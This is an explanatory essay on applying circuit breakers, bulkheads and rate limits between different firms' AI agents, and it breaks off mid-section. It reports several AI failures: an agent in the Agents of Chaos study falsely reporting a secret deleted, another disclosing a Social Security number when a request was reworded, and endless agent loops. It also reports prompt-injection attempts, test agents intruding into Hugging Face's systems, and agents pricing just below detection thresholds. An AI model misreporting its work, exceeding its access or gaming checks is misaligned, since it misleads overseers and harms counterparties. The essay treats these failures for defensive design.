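# Circuit breakers and bulkheads between the software agents of different firms

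## What circuit breakers and bulkheads do, and what changes between firms

In software, a circuit breaker is a rule that stops a program from calling a partner that keeps failing. A bulkhead gives each partner a fixed share of resources, so that problems with one cannot use up the resources reserved for the others. Engineers devised both for ordinary services that call one another over a network, and often combine them with rate limits, which cap how much a partner may send. A firm can apply the same devices to other firms' agents, which are software that plans and takes actions for a firm, usually built around a language model. The counterparty is the other firm in a transaction, together with the agents acting for it.

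### One slow supplier

Suppose a retailer's ordering system has 200 worker threads. Each handles one customer request from start to finish before taking the next. Fifty requests arrive every second, and ten of them need a stock check from a supplier's service. The supplier normally answers within a tenth of a second, so the stock checks keep about one thread busy.

Now the supplier's service hangs. It still accepts calls but never replies, which is worse for the retailer than a refusal, which would free the thread at once. The retailer's software waits 60 seconds before giving up, which Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, gives as a typical timeout. Ten more threads stall every second, so all 200 are waiting after about 20 seconds. A customer who only wants to correct a delivery address then gets no answer either, even though nothing that request depends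 on has broken. After a minute the first calls time out and free their threads, but a backlog has built up by then, and one in five of its requests calls the supplier and ties up a thread again. Adding servers only delays this, since the larger pool runs out in the same way. Some of the retailer's customers are businesses whose software is now waiting on the retailer and running out of threads too.

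*Release It!, 2nd Edition* (Nygard, 2018) describes a real system in this state. All 3,000 request-handling threads were blocked. A few were calling a back end that had stopped responding, and the rest were waiting, with no time limit, for a free connection to it. Processor use was low on every server, so the machines looked idle, but they were serving nobody. Nygard's slides for a talk, *Failure Comes In Flavours*, list blocked threads as the most common form of "crash" and as very difficult to test for.

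A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failing party causes others to fail. *Cascading Failures* (Hunt, 2007) reprints a passage from the first edition of Nygard's book, in which Nygard explains that a failure jumps from one layer to the next when it triggers bad behaviour in the calling layer. A frequent cause is a drained pool of threads or connections. Another system he describes dropped its database connection after any error and opened a new one for each page request, so when the database was down, the system kept failing to connect and producing error messages. Nygard uses "cascading" only for failures that spread from a system to its callers, and separately treats the spread among servers that share a load. Both directions matter between firms, and the definition above covers both.

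A circuit breaker would sit in the retailer's own software, between the ordering system and the supplier. It counts recent failures and trips when they pass a threshold. Further stock checks then fail immediately, without a call to the supplier, until a later trial call shows that the service has recovered. Meanwhile, the retailer can tell customers that availability is unconfirmed and still take their orders. However, a hung call counts as a failure only when it times out. With a 60-second timeout, the breaker would register the first failure some 40 seconds after the retailer had run out of threads. Microsoft warns that long timeouts on external services weaken a breaker for this reason. With a two-second timeout, hung calls would hold only about 20 threads at a time, and the breaker would start counting failures about two seconds after the first call hung.

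A bulkhead is named after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. The retailer might limit stock checks to 20 of its 200 threads. When the supplier hangs, those 20 threads stall within two seconds and nearly every further stock check is refused immediately, while the other 180 threads keep serving everyone else. The limit works without anyone having to detect the fault, but it leaves some capacity idle on quiet days and causes some needless refusals on busy ones.

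A rate limit is a ceiling on how many requests, or how much value, a counterparty may send in a given time. In the example, the supplier would set it. If a bug made the retailer's software send 500 stock checks a second instead of ten, a limit of 20 a second would hold the load to twice its usual level. If overload caused the hang, a rate limit might have prevented it.

### From one company's services to another firm's agents

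Nygard introduced the circuit breaker and the bulkhead to software engineers in the 2007 edition of *Release It!*, and Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits him with popularising the breaker. The patterns then spread with microservices, in which a company splits one large program into many small services that call one another over a network. Such an application can depend on dozens of services. If it needs 30 of them, each up 99.9 per cent of the time and failing independently, at least one is down about 3 per cent of the time, or some 21 hours a month. In 2012 Netflix publicly released Hystrix, a software library that gave each dependency its own pool of threads. TChannel's *Circuit Breaking* acknowledges that Hyperbahn, a routing layer for such services, adapted its terms and ideas from Hystrix and Nygard's book.

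In a microservice system, one company usually owns both ends of every call. When a breaker trips, an engineer can read the failing service's logs, ask the team that wrote it, restart it, and, if bad records have gone through, restore both sides' data to an earlier state. The breaker only gives the engineer time to do this work. Nygard also had outside systems in mind. In the passage that Hunt reprinted, he tells readers that their system "surely calls out to other enterprise systems" and has to stay up when those go down. A breaker can cut a connection between systems with different owners, but much of the repair afterwards requires one company to own both.

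*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) details what a firm loses when its agents deal with another firm's agents instead of its own. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The paper is an analytical framework that draws on research literature and consultations with industry, and it uses invented examples to illustrate several of the failures between firms. Its list of risks is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

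When the agents belong to different firms, the most obvious loss is that nobody operates both of them. Once the retailer's breaker has tripped, its engineers cannot restart the supplier's agent, reduce its permissions or hold back its next messages to other customers. The supplier's engineers may not know that the retailer has cut them off. Reid and colleagues conclude that no operator can stop a failure alone when it spreads through something many firms share, such as a marketplace or a registry of tools.

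Each firm's logs, identity records and monitoring stop at its own boundary, and neither firm can inspect the design or running state of the other's agent. Reid and colleagues call this condition cross-organisational opacity. A breaker between firms therefore has to work from what crosses the boundary: response times, error messages and the content of the answers. Even after an incident, the retailer may be unable to establish whether the supplier's agent failed or passed on a failure from a third firm it depends on, unless the firms arranged in advance to join their records.

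A failed call that only reads data leaves nothing to undo. But agents also place orders, reserve stock and hand over confidential information, and once the counterparty has acted on such a message, the sender cannot take it back alone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. Someone corrects the limit during a negotiation that lasts several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The company then has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed. A breaker that watches for errors would not have helped, because the exchange may have had no errors. Cutting the connection after the deal would leave the commitment in place, and might block the message that could have cancelled it.

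The hardest change for a circuit breaker to handle is that an agent can answer promptly and in the right format but still be wrong. Some of these errors occur because two firms agree on a message format with a field for "deadline" or "authorised" but attach different obligations to the word. Every automatic check then passes, and the two sides act on different understandings. Other errors are inventions that later agents take for fact. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that had never existed, and the second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had been real and had recently become corrupted. They all tried to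 recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them it had never existed.

A breaker that counts timeouts and error messages would have had little or nothing to count in that episode. A firm also can't rely on agents further down the line to catch such mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three language-model agents that planned a task, carried out the plan and criticised the result, respectively. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. These agents worked as one pipeline, with no boundary between firms to hide information. There is no obvious reason to expect agents to correct more errors between firms, where the receiving side knows less about how an answer was produced.

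### Three settings

How much of the lost control a firm can recover depends on what it has agreed with the other firm. Reid and colleagues classify deployments into three settings, according to the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that runs all the agents in its claims process can inspect, stop or reset any of them, much as a company can with its own microservices. The classification doesn't depend on what the agents are built from, so a company that buys its models from several vendors can still have singular governance.

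Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or because a platform requires them for entry. Online marketplaces work this way, and so would a purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing contract. The rules can define what "deadline" means, require members to report incidents, and allow everyone time to withdraw before a deal becomes final. Such rules partly restore the ability to see across the boundary between firms and to undo actions, but they bind only members.

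In open environments, nobody governs the whole system. An agent meets counterparties over the public internet and may be unable to find out who runs them or what they want. Hostile messages are a practical concern. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in text that other agents would read. They advise firms to treat every counterparty as untrusted, limit what is at stake with each, and fit "agent-level circuit breakers", by which they mean hard ceilings on an agent's rate of actions and use of resources. In older engineering terms, most of these are rate limits. The difference matters in practice because a ceiling applies all the time, while a breaker trips only after signs of trouble.

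A firm can move from one setting to another without noticing. If a customer sends an agent to use a service portal designed for people, the portal's operator may have no reliable way to tell. Deliberate dealings between the agents of different firms were still uncommon in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted generally had several agents but were not deliberately connecting them into systems, even internally. Agents from the company Pactum negotiated with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but the suppliers' negotiators were human. Payment systems were further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets a cardholder authorise an agent to make purchases, had been running in Australia since January 2026. There is therefore little direct evidence about circuit breakers between the agents of different firms. Most of the relevant evidence comes from agents under one operator or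 from older networks with many independent owners, such as internet routing, payment systems and power grids.

Those older networks are useful because cutting a link affects more than the two parties at its ends. A retailer that cuts off a hung supplier saves its own threads, but it also withholds orders from a firm that may recover within a minute, and it must place those orders elsewhere or disappoint its customers. If enough firms cut enough links, firms that are still able to trade can no longer reach one another, which is called fragmentation. Whether separate defences are worth having therefore depends on whether local cutting stops the failure from spreading, so that fewer firms fail, and whether it causes new failures among firms that the original fault would never have reached. One could test both by starting the same fault in the same network with and without breakers.

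## How a breaker cuts off a counterparty and lets it back

A circuit breaker is always closed, open or half-open. While it is closed, requests pass through to the counterparty. When it trips, it opens and refuses them. The terms come from electrical engineering, where current flows only through a closed circuit. After a waiting time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a trial. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again and the waiting time restarts.

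### The settings

Five settings control these changes. The window is the set of recent calls that the breaker checks for failures, either a fixed number of calls or all calls within a fixed number of seconds. The minimum number of calls keeps the breaker from tripping on too little evidence. The failure threshold is the share of calls in the window that must fail before it trips. The waiting time and the number of trial calls control how the breaker lets the counterparty back in.

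The documentation for *CircuitBreaker*, part of the Java library Resilience4j, lists a default for each setting. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses quicker settings for a breaker between a group of coding agents and the language-model provider they all call. One operator runs those agents, so the settings show what suits a busy shared connection. They have not been tried between the agents of different firms.

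| Setting | Resilience4j (default) | Agyemang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Window | last 100 calls | last 20 calls |
| Minimum number of calls | 100 | 20 |
| Failure threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Waiting time | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Trial calls | 10 | 1 |

In pseudocode, a breaker for one counterparty looks like this:

```
to send a request:
    if state = OPEN and WAIT has passed since the trip:
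        state = HALF_OPEN; sent = 0; passed = 0
    if state = OPEN, or state = HALF_OPEN and sent = TRIALS:
        refuse the request and stop
    if state = HALF_OPEN:
        mark the request as a trial; sent = sent + 1
    send the request

when the outcome of a request is known:
    if the request was sent before the last trip: ignore the outcome and stop
    if it was a trial in the current half-open period:
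        if it failed: trip
        else: passed = passed + 1
              if passed = TRIALS: state = CLOSED
    else if state = CLOSED:
        add the outcome to the window and drop the oldest if full
        if the window holds at least MINIMUM outcomes
           and the share of failures >= THRESHOLD: trip

trip:
    state = OPEN; note the time; empty the window
```

In this version, a single failed trial reopens the breaker. The code also ignores the outcome of any request sent before the breaker last tripped, even if the breaker has closed again by the time the outcome arrives. An agent's purchase can take hours to succeed or fail, and an old result is poor evidence of whether the counterparty has since recovered.

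A breaker can be disabled by setting too high a minimum for the number of calls it must record before it can trip. With a minimum of ten, Resilience4j's breaker stays closed even if the first nine calls all fail. If its window covers the last ten seconds and the firm calls the counterparty once an hour, the window never holds ten calls, so the breaker stays closed even if every call fails.

### Speed against false trips

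A false trip cuts off a counterparty that was behaving properly. No threshold rules out false trips, because healthy counterparties sometimes fail too. Suppose a healthy supplier fails 10 per cent of calls, independently of one another, and the firm can tell a failed call from a good one (which is often hard with agents).

A breaker that trips on two failures in the last five calls reacts quickly but often cuts off a healthy supplier. If such a supplier fails one call in ten, the chance that a given window of five calls holds at least two failures is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 8.1 per cent. The window moves forward with every call, so the breaker trips about once in 40 calls. With a rule of ten failures in 20 calls, only about 7 windows in a million would trip it, and false trips come some 400,000 calls apart. But if the supplier then fails completely, that breaker may need ten failed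 calls to trip.

How long it takes to make ten calls depends on the traffic. The table compares a firm that calls the supplier once an hour with one that calls ten times a second, as the retailer did with its stock checks. It leaves out the time each call takes to fail.

| Rule | False trips, one call an hour | Time to trip after complete failure | False trips, ten calls a second | Time to trip after complete failure |
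|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 5 | every 1.6 days | 2 hours | every 4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 failures in a row | every 15 months | 4 hours | every 19 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 failures in 20 | every 46 years | 10 hours | every 11 hours | 1 second |

The choice is easy for the busy firm. It can use even Resilience4j's default threshold of 50 failures in 100 calls, which would trip the breaker within five seconds of a complete failure and practically never by chance. At the firm that calls once an hour, the same default would take about two days to trip the breaker. With a threshold of 10 failures in 20 calls, that firm would still send ten orders, one after another, to an agent that cannot fill them.

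Tripping the breaker after four failures in a row is a good compromise for low traffic when the supplier fails completely. It works less well when only some calls fail, because any success restarts the count. If the supplier begins to fail half its calls, the breaker takes 30 calls on average to trip, which is more than a day at one call an hour.

Failures also tend to occur together, so all these estimates of false trips are too low. The e-commerce company Shopify, in a guide to tuning its own breaker, calculates that a service with a 0.1 per cent timeout rate has a one in a billion chance of three timeouts by accident. That holds only if the timeouts are independent. A brief network fault can cause all three at once, and Shopify warns that such faults can open a breaker when the service isn't down.

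Some false trips come from how a breaker counts failures rather than from chance. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the delivery company DoorDash, where a service called four others at the same time. One of the four returned errors immediately, and the program cancelled the other three calls. The breaker for one of those three counted the cancellation as a failure and opened, although the service behind it had received no requests. A purchasing agent that asks several suppliers for quotes and cancels the other requests when one fails could cut off suppliers that had not failed in the same way.

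### Why thin traffic is worse between firms

Amazon engineer Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated 100 clients calling one service that failed at random. Each client had a breaker that stopped its retries based on the failure rate in its own few calls. The breakers started tripping at around half the failure rate they should have, because some clients' calls happened to fail more often than the true rate. When he divided the same number of requests among 1,000 clients, the breakers again tripped too early. These were simple simulated clients, but agents would have the same sampling problem.

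A company with a busy microservice can pool the results from all its callers. A firm with 300 suppliers has 300 separate records, many of them short, and one supplier's failures are weak evidence about another. The firm also can't read a supplier's logs to make up for a short record. Brooker notes that clients could share what they know, though this adds a good deal of complexity even when the clients don't belong to competing firms.

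Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to setting alarms for services, addresses the same shortage of data. At ten requests an hour, a single failure gives an hourly error rate of 10 per cent. Google suggests sending artificial requests to get more data, or combining several small services that share a likely cause of failure, such as a common database. Both remedies are harder to use between firms. Answering artificial requests uses the supplier's resources, so the supplier may charge for them or block them, and the customer usually can't see which of the supplier's agents share a database. Google also warns that when services are combined, one small service can fail completely without raising the combined error rate enough to trigger an alarm.

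False trips may also do more harm when the caller is an agent. A browser can usually request a web page again if it fails to load, but an agent partway through a long task may have changed files and built up a conversation history that it cannot recover. Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents on one shared connection and lost three to connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for language models. A false trip during a negotiation could waste work on both sides. It makes sense for a breaker between firms to refuse new transactions but let through messages that finish, correct or cancel those already under way, unless the firm suspects those messages are harmful.

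### What to cut

The breaker described so far cuts off a whole firm. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, objects that large systems rarely fail as a whole. His example is a database split into three parts by the first letter of the customer's name. A conference called AaronCon sends a rush of sign-ups to the part that holds A to H, which starts to fail while the other two work normally. If the breaker trips, customers such as Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them, and if it doesn't trip, it helps no one. Brooker writes that breakers are "designed to turn partial failures into complete failures", whereas engineers design modern systems to keep serving some users when they can't serve all.

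The objection applies at least as strongly to a counterparty with several agents. Suppose a supplier has separate agents for quotes, orders and returns, and the order agent starts failing every call. If a single breaker covers the whole supplier and trips at a 50 per cent failure rate, whether it trips depends on the share of calls that are orders. At 60 per cent, the breaker trips and also cuts off the two agents that work. At 30 per cent, it stays closed and every order keeps failing.

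The usual reply is to cut more narrowly, with a separate breaker for each part that might fail on its own. Shopify does this for its data stores, so that the loss of one doesn't cut off dozens of others. A firm dealing with another firm's agents has at least four scopes to choose from:

- **The whole firm.** This suits a fault that its agents probably share, such as a network outage or stolen credentials.
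- **One agent.** This suits a crash or a faulty update, provided that the agent has an identity the counterparty can't simply replace. A firm that starts a fresh agent for every conversation would leave such a breaker with one call to judge by.
- **One type of transaction.** The supplier may quote correctly but mishandle refunds.
- **One principal**, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent is acting. A travel platform's agents may book for thousands of customers, of whom one is sending requests that always fail.

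Meiklejohn and colleagues show how a breaker with too wide a scope can block requests that would have worked. Their case study simplifies a real DoorDash bug that affected one type of order but broke cancellation for all types. In the study, only takeaway orders fail to cancel, but takeaway and delivery cancellations run through the same code, with the order type passed along as a detail, so a breaker on that code blocks both. They propose breakers that take account of such details, and say that someone has to choose which details matter. For that bug, order type is a sensible basis for a separate breaker, but the customer's identity probably isn't.

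In another DoorDash case, a bot crawling the site sent malformed requests, and a service deep inside the system correctly rejected them. The next service turned the rejections into general server errors. A breaker further up counted these errors until it opened and cut off other users. If the breaker had kept a separate count for each requester, it could have blocked only the bot.

A breaker with a narrower scope sees fewer calls, so it takes longer to detect a failure. A supplier with four agents and three types of transaction needs 12 breakers if each combination has its own. At one call an hour, spread evenly, each breaker sees a call every 12 hours, and a rule that opens it after ten failures in 20 calls takes five days to detect a complete failure. When every part fails at once, each breaker still has to count its own failures before it opens. Shopify calculates that a worker process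 calling 40 data stores, with a one-second timeout and three failures needed per breaker, spends at least two minutes waiting before all 40 breakers are open. Meiklejohn and colleagues list the effect of divided counts on detection speed as an open question.

A firm can avoid part of that drawback by counting one call towards several breakers. A failed refund can count against the refund type, the agent that handled it and the agent's firm. If four calls in a row fail across three agents, a firm-wide breaker can trip even though no agent's own breaker has recorded more than two failures. To meet Brooker's objection, the firm-wide breaker should require failures from several agents or transaction types, so that one broken part can't trip it. But counting calls this way only helps with faults that match the categories the calling firm tracks. A customer who doesn't know that the supplier divides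 its accounts by surname has no reason to track failures by surname.

### Trial transactions

A tripped breaker needs evidence that the counterparty has recovered. The simplest test is a health check, a special request that the counterparty answers to confirm that it is running. Microsoft suggests health checks as an alternative to letting real requests through. Like Google's artificial traffic, a health check can succeed while real requests fail. For example, a supplier's agent may be running and answer the check even though the system that reserves stock is down.

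Shopify's breaker tests whether a service has recovered by sending it a real request. This is harmless when reading from a data store, because a failed trial causes only one timeout. It is riskier with a purchase order. If the supplier receives the order and ships the goods but the confirmation gets lost, the breaker records a failure and tries again, so three trials may leave the firm with three shipments.

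A safe trial between firms should test the part that failed and commit the firm to no more than it can afford to lose. To test quoting, the firm can request a price it already knows. To test ordering, it can reserve stock under a reservation that lapses unless confirmed, or place a small order for something it needs anyway. Each trial should carry a unique number so that the supplier can recognise a repeat and avoid filling it twice. The firm should also check its own records for the result, such as a bank entry or a delivery, before counting the trial as a success. A successful small trial does not show that larger orders will work. A supplier's agent might handle $50 orders itself and pass $5,000 orders to an approval system that is still broken, so it is prudent to raise order values in steps after the breaker closes.

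The number of trials involves the same trade-off as the threshold. In Shopify's example, a service still fails 90 per cent of calls. A breaker that closes after one successful trial would close wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and requiring three successes in a row would cut that to 0.1 per cent. But requiring more successes also keeps out healthy counterparties more often. The supplier that normally fails 10 per cent of calls would fail at least one of three trials 27 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten trials 65 per cent of the time.

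Resilience4j avoids most of this by applying its failure threshold to the trials as a group. With ten trials and a threshold of 50 per cent, the healthy supplier stays cut off in about 0.2 per cent of rounds, and the one that fails 90 per cent of calls gets back in about 0.015 per cent. That accuracy is worth ten stock checks, but it may not be worth ten purchases, which would take ten hours at one an hour. By default, Resilience4j's breaker also stays half-open until all the trials have finished, with no time limit, and refuses all other calls in the meantime. A single trial order that never gets an answer could keep the supplier cut off indefinitely, so trials between firms need a deadline.

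The wait before each round of trials can grow. Microsoft suggests a few seconds at first and a few minutes if the fault persists, which spares both sides pointless trials during a long outage. But a supplier that recovers just after a failed trial has to wait out the longest interval.

### When a person should close the breaker

Automatic closing works when a successful trial is good evidence that the fault has gone. If a supplier's service was timing out and now answers promptly, the fault has probably gone. But an agent that quotes a wrong price once in 50 times would pass three trials in a row 94 per cent of the time, even if nobody had fixed it. An agent that an attacker controls can behave well until the trials end.

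Two proposals for systems of many agents similarly limit when work may resume, though neither is evidence that such limits work. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) would mark an agent as unavailable after three failed deliveries in a row and let it register again by itself, but would require a person to release a breaker that had tripped on the quality of the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes a controlled market for agents, would resume full operation only after someone or something has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Between firms, there are good reasons to require a person to release the breaker after wrong or invented answers, a breach of spending authority, or signs of tampering, or while money or goods from the failed transactions remain unaccounted for. Unlike a trial transaction, a person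 can telephone the supplier and ask what happened.

The Resilience4j library has a forced-open state that refuses all traffic until somebody changes the state. Microsoft recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary widely. A person who decides to resume traffic can still put the breaker in the half-open state first, in case the supplier was wrong about having fixed the problem.

Waiting for a person to review a tripped breaker causes delay, particularly at night, and risks that nobody acts. arc42, a reference site for software architects, lists "silent trips" among the ways breakers fail. In a silent trip, the breaker stays open and the system keeps running with reduced service, but its operators don't know that a partner has been cut off. If the partner is another firm, it may not know either. A breaker that waits for a person should alert a named one, tell the counterparty that it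 has been cut off and whom to contact, and pass the case to someone else if nobody has reviewed it within a set time.

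## Judging another firm's agent from outside

A breaker that counts only errors, timeouts and delays does not trip when an agent answers promptly but wrongly. A firm therefore needs other signs of trouble in another firm's agents that it can observe from outside.

### Failures that raise no error

A supplier's agent promises delivery on Friday when the warehouse is empty. A customer's agent that has always ordered 40 units orders 4,000. Two agents thank each other, restate the terms and ask one more question, day after day, without closing a deal. A product description includes a sentence that tells the agent reading it to do something the agent's owner never asked for.

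Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, documented several failures of this sort. They ran six agents with access to email, a chat server, file storage and a command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and were encouraged to try to break them. The study gives no failure rates because its aim was to show that certain failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. One laboratory ran all six agents, but many of the researchers, like a counterparty, had no authority over the agents they wrote to.

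One researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is fewer than 300 tokens an hour, so an ordinary limit on rate or spending would not have stopped it. Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating with each other rather than simply repeating themselves, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

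The idea for this test came from a false alarm. The agents' owner had seen them replying to each other, apparently without end, and had panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The owner had far more access than any counterparty would, and still mistook a conversation that included a human for a loop. Loops can also start without anyone provoking them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the main ways agents within one organisation fail.

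Agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher pressed Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own email software and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox at the provider. A counterparty without access to that mailbox would have had only Ash's report to rely on.

Errors can also make a working agent look broken. An agent called Quinn ran on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its replies broke off with "unknown error" on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model's provider. A conventional breaker would have counted these errors against Quinn and might have cut it off, even though it could answer most other questions.

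### What a counterparty can observe

A firm can observe each of the following signals for itself, but all of them have gaps.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | An agent that is flooding the firm with messages | Slow loops, a few very large requests, harm done by one message |
| Value per hour | An agent trading far more than usual | Losses spread over many small deals, and leaks of confidential data, which have no price |
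| Distance from past prices | Mistyped or manipulated prices | Slow drift, and goods or counterparties with no price history |
| Repeated exchanges | Agents going round in circles | Loops in which the wording keeps changing |
| Broken commitments | Promises that the other firm does not keep | Promises not yet due or impossible to check |
| Failed identity checks | An impostor | A genuine agent that is faulty or obeying the wrong person |

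Counting requests works only if they are similar in size. A researcher in the study by Shapira and colleagues overwhelmed an email server with about ten messages, each with an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes. A limit on data volume would have caught this, but a limit of, say, 100 messages an hour would not.

How well a price check works depends on what the firm compares the price with. Suppose a breaker trips when a weekly price is 10 per cent above the average of the previous four weeks. A supplier that raises its price by 1 per cent a week would not trip it, because the price is never more than about 2.5 per cent above that average, but after a year the supplier would charge 68 per cent more. A breaker that used a fixed price for comparison would catch this increase, but it would also trip when costs rise for every supplier.

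A firm can detect loops by counting the messages since a term of the deal, such as the price, quantity or delivery date, last changed. This would have caught Ash and Flux, whose conversation had no deal to conclude, but it would miss an agent that changes its offer by a cent each time.

Broken commitments are strong evidence because the firm can check them against its own bank entries and deliveries, but this evidence comes late. If goods are due in 30 days and the firm orders once an hour, it will have placed about 720 more orders before it learns that the first has failed. An agent may also break a commitment because it lacks a tool rather than because it is acting in bad faith. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever somebody new addressed it because it could not block messages.

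An identity check shows which agent is sending a message, but not whose instructions the agent is following. An agent named Ash would have passed any such check while it gave a researcher who was not its owner a file listing 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher.

The table omits hidden instructions because they rarely show up in the pattern of traffic. A firm can scan incoming text for commands, but harmful requests can look ordinary. One agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Watching the firm's own agent after it reads a message is usually more reliable. If an agent meant to compare prices starts opening customer files, the firm can stop it regardless of what the message said.

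Asking the other agent whether it is sure adds little, since language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues note in their 2026 report. They add that agents do best where a program can check the result quickly, as in software engineering, and struggle in fields such as law, where checking takes a qualified person. A firm judging a counterparty has the same difficulty. It can compare a stock figure with the delivery that follows, but it may not notice a misread contract clause until there is a dispute.

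### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose a firm deals with 2,000 counterparty agents, of which 4 are misbehaving. Its detector catches 95 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- Offenders flagged: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- Honest agents flagged: 1,996 × 0.01 = about 20
- Share of flagged agents that are offenders: 3.8 / (3.8 + 20) = about 16 per cent

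If the firm cuts off every flagged agent, about five in six of its cuts are false trips. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of agents that are misbehaving in the first place:

| Offenders among 2,000 agents | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 20 | 16% |
| 40 | 38 | 19.6 | 66% |
| 200 | 190 | 18 | 91% |

An alarm is therefore more credible when the firm already knows of a widespread problem, such as a faulty update that many of its suppliers have installed. Without such a problem, the detector must flag no more than about one honest agent in 500 for at least half its alarms to be correct. The firm would also struggle to measure the detector's accuracy. With only four offenders, it can't tell a detector that catches 95 per cent from one that catches 75 per cent. Shapira and colleagues can't supply the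 base rate either, because they looked for failures without measuring how common they are.

If a firm checks every day and the 1 per cent error falls on agents at random each time, 26 per cent of the honest agents, or about 520, receive at least one false alarm within 30 days. In practice the same agents may keep triggering false alarms, for example because their business is seasonal. Fewer firms are then affected, but those firms lose trade repeatedly.

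A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the firm applies another detector with the same error rates to the 24 or so flagged agents, and cuts off only those that fail both tests, it cuts off 3.6 offenders and 0.2 honest agents on average, so 95 per cent of its cuts are correct. But a shop's agent restocking before a holiday would fail a test for unusual volume and probably also one for unusual spending. If half of the falsely flagged agents fail the second test as well, only about 27 per cent of the cuts are correct. Using another agent as the second test has a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that agents tend to reinforce each other's errors. Models from the same supplier may also make the same mistakes.

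A firm can still be right to act on a detector's alarms when most of them are false. With 20 false alarms for every 3.8 correct ones, cutting off every flagged agent is worthwhile if a harmful agent would cause more than about five times the loss from cutting off a harmless one. An agent that could empty an account easily meets that condition, unlike one that occasionally misquotes postage. The firm can also reduce the loss from false alarms by asking a person at the other firm to confirm an unusual order before refusing it.

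### How long recognition took in July 2026

In the one well-documented case of one firm's agents harming another firm, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week". In a later timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of Monday 13 July. The company therefore seems to have recognised the intrusion at about the time it ended.

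On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the activity had stopped, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams were in contact.

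The 17,600 actions averaged about 163 an hour, which is unremarkable for automated traffic. The retailer in the first section sends its supplier 36,000 stock checks an hour. The average hides any bursts, but a limit on hourly requests could easily have been too high to catch the hack. Counting by agent would have made it even harder to detect. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote after working at OpenAI's offices, covers the agents' part in this "multi-day hack". Forlini gives the report's count of participants as 700, which comes to about 25 recorded actions each.

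The case concerns an intrusion, not trade between agents, so it can't show how quickly a firm would notice bad quotes or orders. But it suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on its counterparty for a warning, since the operator recognised the problem last. It also shows a limit of breakers that act on a named counterparty. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were behind it, even though their operator was one of its customers.

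### Staying under the threshold

An offender can also learn how much it can get away with if the threshold is fixed. If a buyer's breaker trips when a price is 10 per cent too high, a supplier's agent can charge 9 per cent too much on every order. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because an agent that adjusts its offers to what buyers accept will tend to end up just below the point at which they refuse.

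One remedy is to add up small excesses, a method that factories use to catch machines drifting out of adjustment. For each order, the buyer adds the percentage by which the price exceeds the expected one, subtracts an allowance of, say, 3 points, and never lets the total fall below zero:

```
total = max(0, total + excess - 3)
if total >= 30: trip
```

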